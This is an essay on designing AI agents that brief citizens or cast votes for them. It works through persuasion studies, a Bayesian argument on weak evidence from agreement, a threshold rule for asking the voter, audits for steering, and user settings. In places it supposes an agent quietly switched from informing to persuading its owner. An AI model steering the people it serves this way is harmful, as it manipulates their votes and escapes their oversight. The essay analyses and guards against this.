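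Persuasion of this kind can change how people intend to vote. Antena 3's *ChatGPT poate schimba opiniile politice ale oamenilor. Ce au descoperit cercetătorii*, a Romanian version of an AFP report, describes experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate. David Rand, one of the lead researchers, said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, as did about one in 25 in the United States, but that intentions don't always match votes. The chatbots mostly used politeness and evidence, and those that could not use facts were much less persuasive.

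These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a referendum is decided on one day, so an effect that later fades can still change the result. An agent that talks to its owner every week could also renew the effect before it fades.

All these models were instructed to persuade people, and a model instructed to inform them evenhandedly might change their views much less. But a company could switch the agent from informing to persuading by changing a few lines of its instructions, and Marta would probably not notice.

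### Why her agreement is weak evidence

Suppose the agent estimates that Marta would vote yes if informed, then briefs her, and she says yes. How strongly her answer supports the estimate depends on how likely she would have been to say yes if the estimate had been wrong, though the company may present her answer as proof that it was right.

Say that the estimate has a 50% chance of being right before the briefing. If her informed vote really is yes, she agrees 90% of the time. If it is really no, a persuasive briefing might still win her over 48% of the time, to borrow the models' success rate with opponents. (This is only a rough guide, since some of those opponents may have had good reason to switch.) The probability that the estimate was right, given that she agreed, is

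0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.48) = 0.65

so her agreement has raised it only from 50% to 65%. With a balanced briefing that misled her just 10% of the time, the same agreement would raise it to 90%. Her refusal is far more informative. If she says no even after the persuasive briefing, the chance that her informed vote is yes falls to about 16%.

The agent gets better evidence by asking Marta, before any briefing, whether she would support the charge if it paid for buses, because its choice of arguments can't have produced her answer. The question still has to be fair, since she might have answered differently if it had also mentioned the care workers. The agent also can only ask about facts it already suspects are important to her.

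An outside auditor could test for steering across many users. Before a referendum, the auditor would randomly divide volunteers into four groups. One would get nothing, one would get only the ordinance, one would get the agent's usual briefing, and one would get a briefing from the same agent after it was instructed to favour the opposite vote. Everyone would then vote in a mock ballot and take a quiz on the facts and each side's best arguments.

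If the usual briefing changes people's views much more than the ordinance does, but its readers score no higher on the quiz, the briefing is probably steering them. If both briefings win over most of their readers, a reader's agreement is better evidence of which briefing she got than of what she would think if informed. The auditor should also check each claim, since readers won't reliably spot false ones, and ask everyone again after a few weeks.

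Such a test has limits if the briefing is a conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of assigning someone to a type of conversation, not the effect of what that person and the chatbot say. A therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot will have different conversations. So an auditor could show that an agent steers people on average, but would have to send everyone fixed text to find out which arguments steer them.

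### Ask only when the agent is unsure and the issue matters

Since Marta won't read 300 briefings, the agent needs a way to choose which ones to send. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed one for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote on how to run a project or spend shared money, sometimes on thousands of decisions. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin objects to the usual solution of delegating votes because a small group ends up in control and everyone else loses influence once they have delegated. He would give each member a personal model trained on their past messages and stated values. It would handle routine votes by itself but ask its owner when it was unsure about something important.

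Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* presents this design as an alternative to handing government over to AI. Like Schneier and Sanders' proxy, Buterin's agent asks its owner when it can't determine her position, but only if the issue matters.

"Unsure" here seems to mean unsure how the owner would vote. An agent that was certain Marta would vote no would therefore never ask her about the congestion charge, however wrong she was about the revenue. A designer can partly fix this by having the agent compare her mirrored vote with her informed one. Let *m* be the probability that she would vote yes today, *i* the probability that she would vote yes if informed, and *s* her own rating, from 0 to 1, of how much she cares about the subject. The threshold for asking is 0.2.

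1. Work out the doubt about each possible vote. For a yes, it is the larger of 1 − *m* and 1 − *i*. For a no, it is the larger of *m* and *i*.
2. Call the smaller of these two doubts *d*.
3. If *s* × *d* is at least 0.2, send her the facts that best explain the gap between *m* and *i*, ask how she wants to vote, and cast her answer.
4. If *s* × *d* is below 0.2, and *m* and *i* are on the same side of 0.5, cast the vote they both favour.
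5. If they are on opposite sides, or if she doesn't answer a question, use the fallback she chose in advance: the mirrored vote, the informed vote or a blank.

Marta's neighbour Ines doesn't drive to work. In the invented survey, people like her had a 0.43 chance of supporting the charge now and a 0.71 chance if informed. The doubt about a yes is 0.57, because she would probably vote no today, and the doubt about a no is 0.71, so *d* is 0.57. If she rates transport at 0.6, *s* × *d* is 0.34 and the agent asks her. If she rates it at 0.3, the result is 0.17, and the agent uses her fallback without asking, because the two estimates favour opposite votes.

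A poor estimate of *i* does less harm here than in an agent that always casts informed votes, because a false alarm only sends Ines one unnecessary message. A missed alarm is more serious, and Marta's case shows how it could happen. She has told her agent that she opposes the charge, so *m* is perhaps 0.05. The survey model accounts for her driving but has no variable for her concern about buses, so it puts *i* at 0.25. The doubt about a no, *d*, is then only 0.25. If she rates transport at 0.7, *s* × *d* is 0.175, and the agent casts her mistaken no without asking. The designer could prevent this by adding a rule that the agent always asks when a document contradicts a reason the citizen has given.

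A lower threshold catches more of Marta's mistakes but sends her more messages, and she may stop reading them. If the company's model sets *s* by judging what is important, the company controls which mistakes she hears about. Using her own ratings is safer, but they leave out how much a measure matters to everyone else. A measure on housing for care workers might matter enormously to them but score 0.1 with her, so she would never learn that she had misunderstood it.

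### Her aims and the experts' facts

The philosopher Thomas Christiano divides political work between citizens, who choose society's aims, and experts and officials, who work out the means. An agent can apply the same division to a single ballot. For the congestion charge, it takes the value of better buses (*B*) and the cost of the charge (*C*) from Marta, and it takes the probability that the money reaches the buses (*p*) from people who have studied the ordinance. The result is her informed vote, which is yes.

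Some voters already use chatbots like this. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, as he spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it his principles, such as usually voting Republican but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and it gave him the candidates' records. One Senate candidate had published little detail about immigration, and ChatGPT left her position open instead of assuming that she held the usual Democratic one. An agent that casts votes also needs to avoid mistaking a party's usual position for a candidate's, which is an easy error to make.

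The design fails when Marta's aims already contain factual beliefs. Suppose she sets *B* at 6 because she thinks 3,000 of her neighbours depend on the bus, when the real number is 1,500. An agent that treats the 6 as a pure value votes yes, but one that checks where the number came from might halve it and vote no, since 0.95 × 3 − 4 = −1.15. She may also object to a means for its own sake, as she does to paying to use a public road. An agent that leaves the choice of means to experts would ignore that objection.

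The essay *Democracy on Mars 3*, which imagines how settlers might design a democracy from scratch, argues that people's moral and factual views are entangled. It presents this as an objection to futarchy, a proposal in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. As a remedy, it suggests a long conversation in which an AI adviser helps a voter discover what lies behind her convictions. For example, someone who wants both lower taxes and better schools could find out how much of one she would give up for the other.

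The essay also raises the question of where helping someone face her contradictions becomes persuading her to adopt new views. This is a practical problem, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14 minutes of text shifted people's opinions considerably. A conversation meant to separate Marta's aims from her beliefs could easily change both. An agent could limit the risk by asking about her aims before telling her anything about the ballot, and by keeping a record of her answers that she can correct.

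### Mirror her where experts disagree

Given the trade-off that Fulay and colleagues found, a designer could also use informed votes only where experts agree and mirror the citizen everywhere else, to try to keep the benefit and avoid the drift towards the model's default. The evidence for this is indirect, because their prompts produced interest-based votes, not informed ones.

The difference matters even when the experts all agree. Suppose Marta's brother knows that fluoride in the water is safe but objects to the city medicating people who haven't agreed to it. An agent that changed his vote on fluoridation from no to yes would be following the experts instead of him.

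Sorting whole issues into "agreed" and "contested" also fails to correct Marta's mistake. Congestion charges are politically contested, so the agent would follow her current preference and vote no, even though nobody who has read the ordinance disputes where the money goes. Sorting individual claims works better. The agent then corrects *p*, because the ordinance settles it, and leaves *B* at 6 if transport researchers disagree about how much the service will improve. It therefore votes yes, though this could change to a no if the researchers later agreed that the improvement would be small.

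Somebody has to certify which claims are settled, and campaigners would try to influence whoever does. Opponents of the charge who couldn't refute a claim could pay for enough doubtful studies to have it classed as contested, and every agent would then go back to mirroring voters who were wrong about it. A designer could make this harder by counting only disagreements that survive a review by people from both campaigns, but genuine minority views would sometimes fail that review too.

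### Settings she can change

The last design lets the citizen choose the instruction. Marta might tell her agent to send her corrections on transport, follow her current preferences on schools, follow its estimate of her informed ones on water mains, and leave a question blank if it can't reach her. She can change any of these choices at any time. This design provides the clearest form of consent, and it can include all the others as options.

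Letting Marta choose an instruction for each subject works only as well as she knows which subjects she is ignorant about. She feels sure about the congestion charge, so she is likely to choose mirroring for the subject on which she most needs a correction. Many people will never open the settings, which leaves the decision to whoever chose the defaults. A reasonable default is to brief her, ask how she wants to vote, and leave the question blank if she doesn't answer. This avoids both repeating a known mistake and casting a vote she hasn't approved. The drawback is that her side loses votes if its supporters are slower to reply than its opponents.

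The power to revoke helps a citizen only if she checks how her agent votes. HABERMOLT lets its users edit everything and emails them an action to review each week, but few had ever revised an opinion. A monthly list of the votes on which the mirrored and informed estimates differed would be short enough to read and would show her what she gave up under each setting.

Revoking also has to take effect before the polls close. *Democracy on Mars 3* mentions liquid democracy, in which voters can switch between voting directly and leaving the choice to someone they trust, but it warns that internet voting is almost certainly inadvisable with present technology. Without internet voting, software can't cast a binding vote. Under any of these designs, Marta's agent could still prepare a draft ballot, with a line explaining each answer that differs from what she would have said before. She would take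 the draft to the polling station and could overrule the agent by marking the other box.
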